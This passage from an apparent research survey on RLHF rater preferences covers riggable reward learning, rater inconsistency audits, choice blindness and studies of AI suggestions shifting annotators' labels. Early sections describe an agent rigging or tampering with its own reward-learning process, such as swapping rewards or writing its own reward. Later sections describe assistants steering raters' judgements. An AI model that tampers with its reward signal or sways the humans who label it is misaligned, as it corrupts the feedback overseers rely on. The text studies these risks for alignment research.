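Here h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed, μ is a possible environment, and R is a reward function. In an uninfluenceable process, h matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

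Unriggability stops an agent from pushing its learning towards an easier goal on average. It also stops the agent from choosing actions that are certain to lower its reward under every goal it might learn. For example, if asking the mother carried a penalty of 1 whichever career was right, the child with the known parents would still ask her, to get 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor.

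An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The probability that it is rewarded for a white victory is still one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can now earn its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. Only the stronger condition rules out this swap.

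Suppose the ibuprofen rater will choose B after hearing that B is more complete, and A after hearing that A is more careful. If the model in training chooses which remark the rater hears, the feedback is riggable, just as the child's choice of career is. If the rater instead has a firm view and reports it after either remark, the feedback is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that somebody *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing, because the target no longer depends on what is written there. Applied to raters, this method makes the prior preference the target.

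The guarantee protects against tampering but does not ensure that the target is a good one. In a small simulation of the career problem, the researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was correct and scored agents against it. An agent that asked the father, who was nearer, earned 2.45 on average, while one that followed the mother earned 5.0. The ranking would have reversed if the researchers had chosen the father's answer as the standard. They also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Developers who let raters correct their earlier feedback therefore lose the guarantee, while those who forbid corrections risk lock-in.

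### Is the prior preference the right target?

One argument for the prior preference is autonomy. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users. Many of them wanted it to leave the decision to the human, and others worried about bias, though they disagreed about its direction. These respondents were a minority, and they objected to influential AI in general. Their objection applies better to users choosing between two replies for themselves than to paid annotators, who are often applying someone else's guidelines.

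A second argument is that if an AI changes what people prefer, their new preferences can't also serve as independent evidence that the change was good for them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes this point about purchases and engagement, and proposes that stronger influence should require stronger safeguards, such as disclosure, reversibility and separate measures of well-being. The argument is strongest when raters talk with the model they are judging, but it also applies to a separate assistant, because a label it has influenced isn't independent evidence that the influence was good. The prior preference has the advantage that the assistant had no part in producing it.

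But if raters construct their preferences while answering, there may be no prior preference to protect. The envelope method would still produce a target, because a rater without an assistant would have pressed one button or the other. That choice, though, might have depended on the order of the answers or the first sentence the rater noticed. Making the learning uninfluenceable would then preserve an arbitrary choice. Kanwal and Tran also point out that any interaction design favours some actions over others, so removing the assistant doesn't leave the rater free of influence.

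A real prior preference can also be poorly informed. A rater who never reached B's fifth paragraph did prefer A, but only to a version of B without the kidney warning. Training on that label would apply the preference to the full answer, which the rater hadn't read.

### Helping people work out what they want

Some researchers think an AI should take an active part in forming users' preferences. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) give the example of someone buying hiking boots for the first time. The buyer can state a size and a budget, but may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects what ground the boots can handle. Asking such a buyer what lug depth they prefer won't help until they learn what it is.

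The paper divides product features by what a person needs to form a preference. For *search* features, such as price, asking the person is enough. For *experience* features, people need to see examples before they know what they like. For *credence* features, such as the difference between two fabrics, they need an explanation. The same feature can fall into different groups for different people. In a test, 25 participants imagined shopping for a sweater, and every one of them asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after explanations. The study counted any preference they wrote down, so it can't show whether they would have kept it later.

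The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents help such shoppers. It has 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each user's target is an item that a real person bought or rated highly, but the user is at first aware of only a few of the features that matter. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user, played by a language model, picks one using only the preferences formed so far. The score is the share of users who pick their target.

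None of the five models tested, which newer models have since overtaken, scored above 56% in any domain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when users had to form preferences during the conversation. The agents asked many questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features, and no agent helped users form more than 54% of their preferences on average in any domain. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue, its score rose from 36% to 46%.

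CoShop also offers some support for informing people instead of deciding for them. When users were given complete descriptions and all of their own preferences, they picked the target more often than the agent ranked it first. By analogy, an assistant that told a rater about the kidney warning might produce a better label than one that said which response was better, though choosing a sweater is very different from judging medical advice.

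The benchmark greatly simplifies how preferences form. A single suitable question, example or explanation is enough to form a preference, which then never changes. More importantly, the target item is fixed before the conversation begins. The agent can help users discover what they want but cannot change it, so everything it adds to their preferences is correct by definition. A misleading recommendation can lead a user to the wrong item, which the benchmark counts as a failure because the item doesn't match the target. When a rater compares two pieces of prose, nobody has a record of the right choice, and a preference that the assistant revealed may look just like one that it created.

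The same uncertainty affects proposals to use such conversations in training. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which a language model guides users through a reflective dialogue and then builds a personal reward model from what they say. Its premise is that people turn vague values into definite preferences by reflecting on them. If so, those preferences depend partly on what the model asks them to reflect on.

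### What the person would endorse

The target could be what the person would endorse once informed about the options and aware of how the assistant had influenced them. This is a middle position between serving the prior preference and accepting whatever the rater says last. *Position* (2024), a review of research on human–AI alignment, lists a similar goal from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, in which an AI follows a person's informed preferences by doing what they would want it to do if they were rational and informed.

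The idea distinguishes the two ibuprofen stories better than the labels do. Suppose both raters later learn that the remark drew their attention to completeness, and both see their original reasons for choosing A. The rater who had missed the kidney warning would probably still prefer B, since the warning matters however they came to notice it. The rater who had objected to B's flat yes might well return to A, because learning about the influence gives them a reason to look again and their original reasons remind them of the objection.

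But the timing of the endorsement matters. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can also change how people judge the result, as it does with Bob, and would require people to approve both before and after. Kanwal and Tran's version requires that people not reject the course of events given their final preferences. On its own, this would allow a system that had fully converted Bob, so they also propose limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences or beliefs. Pettigrew's test protects Bob, but it also rules out nudging Diana, and it is hard to apply to people who had no view beforehand. Such people might still approve a process in advance, such as hearing about facts they had missed, without knowing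 which answer it would lead them to.

Developers also cannot collect labels from an ideally informed rater. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers who define the good by what an ideal observer would approve have described that observer as knowing everything. A developer has to estimate what raters would think if they were ideally informed, and the estimate depends on a theory of which of their actual answers are mistakes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) accepts that if people's deep preferences differ from both what they say and what they do, serving them requires normative constraints that developers do not learn from the users themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) faces the same problem when it classifies real conversations by whether an AI has moved users away from their "authentic values", since somebody has to decide from a transcript which values those are.

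The information would often come from the assistant whose influence is in question. One assistant might start by explaining drug interactions, while another might start with the downsides of vague medical advice. Even if both were accurate and open about what they were doing, the same rater might prefer A with the first assistant's help and B with the second's, and endorse the choice in each case.

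Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the system chose, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. Even the cautious ParetoUD rule therefore allows the system to act, but it permits both careers equally, and Taylor will be glad of either one.

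## How stable raters' judgements are without an assistant

Suppose a rater picks answer A, reads an assistant's comment that B is more complete, and then picks B. The comment may have changed the rater's mind, but some raters would have switched anyway when asked again. Measuring the assistant's effect therefore requires knowing how often raters change their judgements without one.

### Asking the same people twice

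The simplest test of stability is to show people a pair they have already judged. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test, from a study of whether people like chatbot replies that draw on personal details. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories and chose between two replies to each. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 pairs, or 68%. Where they had first called a reply "much better", they preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers had picked pairs in which the two replies differed substantially.

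In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who chooses A with probability p each time gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% fits p = 0.8, which is a margin of 1.39. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so the "slightly better" judgements were not far above chance. The conversion is rough because it treats every pair as equally hard, and because a move to "about the same" did not count as agreement. With only 75 judgements, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 77% even if they were all independent, and the gap between strong and weak preferences could be due to chance.

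When raters in an experiment judge a pair, consult an assistant and judge again, many labels could therefore change even if the assistant had no effect. The fair comparison is with a group that judges twice without an assistant. Raters who judge again within minutes will probably repeat their first judgement more often than these ten did after three days, because they remember it.

Some judgements are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the responses in reversed order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the first. That standard would be lenient for preferences, since one point can separate "about the same" from a vote for B. Although individual annotators were steady by this standard, they agreed only modestly with one another,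 scoring 0.37 for overall similarity on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Rewording the instructions also has a modest effect. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had ten annotators work through 650 data points under differently phrased instructions. It reports human agreement of 0.80 on a similar scale, with a change of about 0.07 from the phrasing. The paper cites an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

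### The audit of PRISM and PluriHarms

Preference datasets seldom include repeats, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing datasets for items similar enough to serve as repeats. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes the first, in which 1,500 people talked with chatbots, often about contested values, and scored the replies without guidelines on what makes a reply good. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example of a 0. Both datasets contain scores for single items, which are related to preference labels but not the same thing.

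To find matches, the researchers turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They required a similarity of at least 0.90 in PRISM and 0.70 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the same rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in each dataset. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

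One rater scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The user had written "Hello" and the chatbot had replied with a greeting and an offer of help.

Ghafouri and colleagues then took the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical, and sorted them into four categories. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average.

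| Category | What the researchers think happened | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but answered anyway | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater weighed the considerations differently each time | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the reply or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
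| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater had a real view that was not yet firm | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The term "non-attitude" comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. He concluded that they had no opinion to report.

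The categories are interpretations, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, so the researchers predictably classified all 18 greetings and pleasantries as non-attitudes. A rater might also have scored the greeting against different rival replies, or at a different point in a conversation. The 57% figure for non-attitudes does not describe PRISM ratings in general, because the researchers classified only inconsistent cases.

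The classification is part of a larger set of diagnostics. *Temporal* consistency compares a rater's answers to the same item at different times. For scores, it is the share of repeated items on which the two answers differ by no more than a set tolerance, such as 15 points. *Framing* consistency compares answers to items that differ only in wording, and *order* consistency compares answers to the same pair shown in both orders. *Cross-item* consistency measures whether a rater's answers to different questions about the same value agree with each other. Low temporal consistency suggests a non-attitude, while sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference.

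None of these checks would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", or one who always prefers the longer answer. Consistency makes it more likely that a rater has a preference, but it doesn't show that the preference is about what the developer wanted to measure.

### How far to trust the matches

The headline rates include both unstable judgements and reasonable changes of score. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, the rater scored two different texts, and one may have been better. The paper doesn't report how many pairs with identical replies received consistent scores, so readers can't calculate a retest rate for PRISM from its data.

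A robustness check in the appendix uses the same 0.90 threshold but lists more PRISM pairs (43,933) and a higher inconsistency rate (54.9%, compared with 19.9%). The paper does not explain the difference. The larger count may come from pairing different models' replies to the same prompt, which raters would have had good reason to score differently. The paper's claim that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs is much closer to the higher rate.

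All 673 observations behind the PluriHarms figure come from only seven pairs of prompts. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting request, from harmless to plainly harmful, and kept at most two. A search for similar prompts is therefore likely to pair two versions of the same request, which were meant to receive different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the seven pairs differed in harm. In one, the first prompt asks how a school records grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps on its pupils. Raters scored them 28 and 51 on average, and anyone who scored them that far apart counted as inconsistent.

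The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test. Of raters' paired scores, 71% were within 15 points of each other, 12% were 16 to 30 points apart, and 17% were further apart than that. Only 5% of raters scored two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives more than 30 points apart, but 24% did so for two requests to help someone tamper with a nuclear reactor's safety systems, including one who gave 100 to the first and 0 to the second.

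The two reactor requests also had different average scores, 80 and 65, which matters more for a reward model because collecting more ratings would not remove the difference. Two questions about reverse-engineering an app produced large individual swings, but these cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. The reactor difference is a framing effect only if the two requests are equivalent. A single researcher judged that they were, but one could argue that they aren't, since the higher-scoring request mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output.

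All of this concerns scores, which can change without changing the preference labels. For example, a rater in a generous mood might add 20 points to every reply and still rank them in the same order.

### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured inconsistency by grouping the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance in random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the scores vary as much within a theme as across themes. The more consistent half of the raters, who had lower ratios, scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, which judged a prompt harmful if most members scored it above the midpoint. They report that removing the more inconsistent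 raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The appendix gives smaller counts. Verdicts flipped for 17 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they included only the less consistent ones. These add up to 28 of 150 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both counts. If so, removing the less consistent raters flips the verdict on about 11% of prompts. Flips are also easy in this dataset because Li and colleagues aimed for almost two-thirds of the prompts to fall near the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can change the majority.

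The ratio is also an odd measure of inconsistency. Prompts on the same theme can range from harmless to dangerous, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them gets a high ratio, while one who gives every privacy question an 80 gets a low one. Because of the 13-point gap, dropping the "inconsistent" half of raters would still make the reward model stricter about harm, whether or not the model became more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

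### Carelessness, noise or no opinion

A few careless raters are unlikely to explain all the inconsistencies in the audit. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items consistently, and that they vary with wording and content. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost nothing about who was inconsistent, so developers can't use those traits to screen out careless raters. Inattention may still contribute, because raters can pass a check without reading every greeting carefully, and boredom would also be worse for some kinds of content than for others. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distress from the work may shift labels too, but they haven't tested this yet.

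Other critics could accept the inconsistency but argue that existing statistical models can handle it. A Bradley–Terry model can give each rater a separate precision, and other models can add effects for particular items. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models might fit the data, but argue that a better fit doesn't tell a developer what to do, because the right response depends on why a rater is inconsistent. If the rater has no preference, the answer contains no preference to recover. If the preference is constructed, the answer contains some information as long as the frame stays fixed. If the rater misread the question, it needs rewriting. They also argue that ordinary noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean one way, as the inconsistent raters' harm scores did. They accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that training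 on it can be defensible.

The distinction between a weak preference and none matters more when raters have an assistant. Without one, it may make little difference to the reward model, since random answers shrink the learned margin without reversing it. But a push from an assistant that barely moves raters with a strong preference can determine which response most raters choose when they have none. If raters have no preference (d = 0) and the assistant pushes against A with β = 1, A's share falls from 50% to 27%. The assistant could therefore largely determine the labels on items where raters have no preference, and its push could well be stronger on those items than on others.

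### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, psychologists asked people to choose between pictures of faces, secretly swapped the chosen picture for the other one, and asked for an explanation. Most people didn't notice, and many explained a choice they had never made. The effect is called choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same swap with chatbot replies.

Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of short replies from an Anthropic preference dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For each person, four of these pages instead showed the reply they had rejected. The other reply was no longer visible, and neither reply was labelled. In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the participant did not say that anything was wrong. Thirty-nine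 participants did not report any of their four swaps.

One participant, choosing between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, picked the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed them the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for providing "specific and accurate information".

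Not all participants were completely fooled. Language models sorted the explanations by which reply they matched, and Wu reports that people then checked the results. In 69 of the 200 swaps (34.5%), the explanation matched the reply the participant had originally chosen, which was no longer on the screen. In 42 (21%), it matched the substitute. Another 71 (35.5%) were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it". In the remaining 18, the participant noticed the swap. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants probably stayed silent out of politeness, haste or doubt about their own memory.

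The experiment gives good reason to distrust the explanations raters give afterwards. It also suggests that people remember poorly which text they chose, or at least don't insist on it. But it doesn't show that the first choice was arbitrary, because a person can pick the Venus answer for a sound reason and forget its wording a moment later. Among the explanations that fitted one reply or the other, 62% fitted the original, which would be surprising if the participants had never had a reason. Wu would have had to ask for the choices again to find out whether they were stable, but left retesting to future work.

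In a side result, the participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is better evidence that their preferences were weak. But they did not necessarily choose at random, because two people with different tastes can each be consistent and still disagree every time.

Wu, who also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, argues that it makes no practical difference whether raters fail to notice a swap or notice it and don't object, because the wrong label stays in the data either way. But in ordinary annotation, the platform has already stored the label and nobody swaps it. The finding applies more directly to an assistant that repeats raters' earlier views back to them. A rater who had just picked the cautious ibuprofen answer might well agree if the assistant said they seemed to value thoroughness. Wu cites earlier studies in which swapping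 people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions.

### Moving raters on purpose

Researchers have also tried to change how raters judge, so that their labels better fit the formula used in training. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues did this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A vehicle loses 1 point for every move and gains 1 for every coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared short clips of the vehicle's path.

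There are two natural ways to score a clip. *Partial return* adds up the points earned within it. *Regret* measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available ones. For a clip with no chance events:

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

Here V is the most that a perfect driver could still earn from a given position. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination, so V(start) is 50 − 6 = 44. In the first clip it drives three moves the wrong way and picks up two coins, for a partial return of −3 + 2 = −1. In the second it drives three moves straight towards the destination, for a partial return of −3. The first clip leaves the vehicle nine moves away, with 41 points still to earn, so its regret is 44 − (−1 + 41) = 4. The second has a regret of 0. With the same points in both cases, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 88% of raters will choose the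 first clip if they go by partial return, and that 98% will choose the second if they go by regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people's preferences towards partial return or regret. In the first study, they showed people each clip's partial return or regret without telling them to use it. In the second, they taught people to calculate the score and practise with it. In the third, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making".

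| Intervention | People per group | Labels moved towards partial return? | Labels moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, judging in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

Showing raters the score requires knowing the true reward in advance, so developers can't do it where they need RLHF. Training raters is practical, but training them to judge by regret did not carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. They also note that the untrained group already judged largely by regret, which left less room for improvement.

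Rewording the question is the cheapest method and the hardest to control. In a follow-up with random events in the game, neither new question moved labels significantly towards its target, and one moved them significantly towards a different target. The groups in the training and wording studies were also very small. The tests compared individual labels, but 50 labels from one person are not independent, so the significance levels probably overstate the strength of the results.

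When raters' labels more closely matched the rule they were taught, the learned reward was usually better. Partial return was an exception. People trained to use it followed it closely, but the reward functions learned from their labels performed worse than those learned from the untrained group's labels. The researchers attributed this to limits on what partial return can reveal about the underlying reward.

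They describe all three methods as changing how people express their preferences but not the underlying reward function. This description is reasonable for the driving game, largely because they had told the participants what every coin and every move was worth. A reworded question couldn't change the value of a coin, only how people used it to compare two clips. The studies did not measure whether participants' own values had changed, and had little reason to, since the instructions supplied the values for the game.

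For chatbot answers, there is no such list of points. Suppose we ask one group of raters which ibuprofen answer is more useful right now, and another which shows better judgement. The first question probably favours B and the second A. Both groups may want the same things and be reporting on different aspects of them, or the question may have led each group to decide what they wanted. The labels fit either explanation, and nobody can look up the true value of a kidney warning to tell which is right.

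Rewording the question also has one advantage over adding an assistant. If the new wording does lead raters to judge by regret, and the training formula is based on regret, the developer can use the formula to infer the reward from the labels. Nobody has a comparable formula for how raters use an assistant's opinion.

### What raters believe about the model

People may also answer differently depending on how they think their answers will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which annotators overrode their own judgement when they believed their responses would train an AI. Raters' answers may also depend on how capable they think the AI is. For example, a short road along a cliff is the better route for an excellent driver but a terrible one for a poor driver.

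*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs affect preferences. One group watched a simulated self-driving car obey the law and overtake safely. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then judged 15 pairs of new clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

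People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, so it is unclear which video caused the difference. The researchers collected responses from 259 people, kept 146 after attention checks, trimmed the groups to 46 each, and analysed only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The result may not hold for hesitant raters, who could be either easier to influence or noisier.

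Unlike a swapped reply or a loaded question, the crash video gave raters relevant information. If a car drives badly, rewarding it for leaving little margin for error is a mistake, so Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations. In their simulations, training usually went best when the rater's belief about the agent's errors was close to the truth. In one exception, an agent that moved at random 10% of the time earned an average of 3.1 points when the simulated rater assumed it was perfect, but only 1.5 when the rater assumed the correct error rate.

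An assistant could shift a rater's beliefs in the same way by commenting on the chatbot in general. A rater who hears that the chatbot is usually right about medicine may be more willing to accept answer B's flat yes on ibuprofen, even though the comment isn't about either answer.

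## Experiments in which raters see an AI's suggestions

Some raters change their answers even when nobody has advised them, so a test of assistance needs a comparison group that works alone. Several research teams have run such tests with simple assistants that show raters an answer, a reason or some evidence and let them decide. Some of these experiments use questions that have a correct answer, while others use questions that don't, as with most choices between chatbot replies.

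### Labels with no agreed answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had five crowdworkers mark the themes in each of 200 excerpts from conversations held in 2022, in which small groups of New Yorkers discussed COVID-19 and their decisions about vaccination. The crowdworkers chose from 20 themes that community workers had drawn up after the conversations, such as "basing decisions on data" or "getting back to normal". Annotators often disagree about which themes a remark expresses, and an answer key can't settle these disagreements.

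One group of annotators worked without suggestions. A second saw a list of labels from OpenAI's model GPT-4 under each excerpt, headed "Suggested tags". A third saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI". A fourth got a form with GPT-4's labels already highlighted. Annotators could reject any label. In total, 410 annotators took part, including those in two replications, one with a different model and one with conversations from Boston.

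The researchers measured how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose:

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions, across the three formats |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The highlighted labels produced the 38%. Telling annotators that the tags came from an AI did not stop them from using the tags.

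These figures also give a rough estimate of β, the shift in log-odds caused by the assistant. The thresholds imply that an individual annotator chose a typical GPT-4 label between 30% and 54% of the time without suggestions, and between 65% and 78% of the time with them. β is therefore roughly between 0.5 and 2, so the value of 1 in the ibuprofen example was realistic.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to grade the AI, as many developers do. They scored GPT-4 by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model applies labels the humans did not choose or misses labels they did. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for the theme "health education and support",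 but stayed at 0.81 for talk about life after the pandemic, where it had already matched the unassisted annotators well.

The suggestions also changed how common some topics seemed in the conversations. Unassisted annotators found only 4 excerpts in which somebody based a decision on data, making this the rarest of the three personal motives for vaccination on the list. Annotators who saw GPT-4's tags found 19, about as many as for wanting to get back to normal. A health department reading the AI-assisted labels might decide to publish more statistics.

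The experiment can't establish that the AI corrupted the labels. Looking for 20 themes in a long excerpt is tedious, and the unassisted annotators may have overlooked some. A suggested tag could have reminded assisted annotators of a theme they would have accepted anyway, much as the remark about completeness led one ibuprofen rater to the kidney warning. Or it could have led them to adopt GPT-4's looser idea of what counts as basing a decision on data. The assisted annotators rated the suggestions between "somewhat" and "overall" helpful. They also felt more confident and thought they understood the community better, although they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unassisted group.

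### Why agreement stops being a sign of quality

Researchers often judge a set of labels by how often the raters agree. When raters work separately and reach the same answer, something about the item probably led them to it. But if they have all read the same AI suggestion, they may agree because of the suggestion.

Suppose five raters have no preference between A and B. When they work alone, all five pick the same answer about 6% of the time. If an assistant adds 2 to each rater's log-odds of picking B, each picks B with a probability of 88%, and all five agree 53% of the time. The second set of labels would score much higher on a quality check based on agreement, even though the raters have learned nothing about A or B.

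A reward model that has learned the assistant's preferences will also pass a test on assisted labels. Testing it against another AI's labels may not help either. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama and GPT-4 labeled excerpts more like each other than like the annotators. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against those of unassisted people.

A small earlier study found the same effect among specialists, who may be harder to sway than crowdworkers. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to label interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one transcript with GPT-4's labels visible and another without them. The experts chose 71% of GPT-4's labels when they could see them and 44% when they couldn't. They also worked more than twice as fast with the labels visible. In an earlier stage, two of the experts drew up a list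 of topics while looking at GPT-4's list, and mostly regrouped or removed its topics. The other two worked without the list and came up with topics that GPT-4 had missed, including policing and surveillance.

Suggestions don't always narrow the range of answers so sharply. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 people marked events in surveillance-style videos and labeled each event as normal or abnormal. Each person did half the videos from scratch and half with an AI's draft. The drafts made annotators 23% faster and raised a measure of agreement between them from 0.62 to 0.67, mainly because annotators agreed more closely on when each event started and ended. The variety of event labels hardly changed. Annotators left only 24% of the AI's segments untouched and reversed its normal or abnormal label in 32% of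 cases.

These annotators may have looked harder at the suggestions because they had to adjust the timing of each segment, whereas Schroeder's annotators could leave a highlighted tag where it was. But labels can change without becoming less varied. If 70% of annotators call an event normal without help and only 30% do so with it, the labels are exactly as varied as before, although the majority verdict has reversed. Gutiérrez and colleagues say their study is too small to rule out subtle shifts.

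*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because its two annotators are too few to show much either way. They checked an AI's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts, and agreed with the AI and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the AI's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers showed the labels again for the next 160 texts to save time.

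### Checking facts with an AI's help

When a question has a known answer, researchers can separate cases where the assistant was right from cases where it was wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's chatbot. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and careful human checkers had already established the correct verdicts.

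The assistant was a model that broke a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of 50 runs on the same sentence that reached the same verdict. On the full set, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unassisted raters.

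Jain and colleagues therefore proposed to let the AI decide the easy sentences and leave the other 280 to people. They then asked whether an assistant that was worse than the raters on those 280 sentences could still help the raters judge them. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
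|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate (79.3%, against 71.3% alone) | No clear change (64.0%, against 61.5% alone) |
| The verdict alone | More accurate | No clear change |
| The verdict and the AI's confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |
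| All of these and the AI's confidence | More accurate (84%) | Less accurate |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing raters quotations without the AI's conclusions was the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. Showing quotations with the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the AI was right, but clearly reduced their accuracy when it was wrong, even though they saw on-screen warnings that the verdict could be incorrect.

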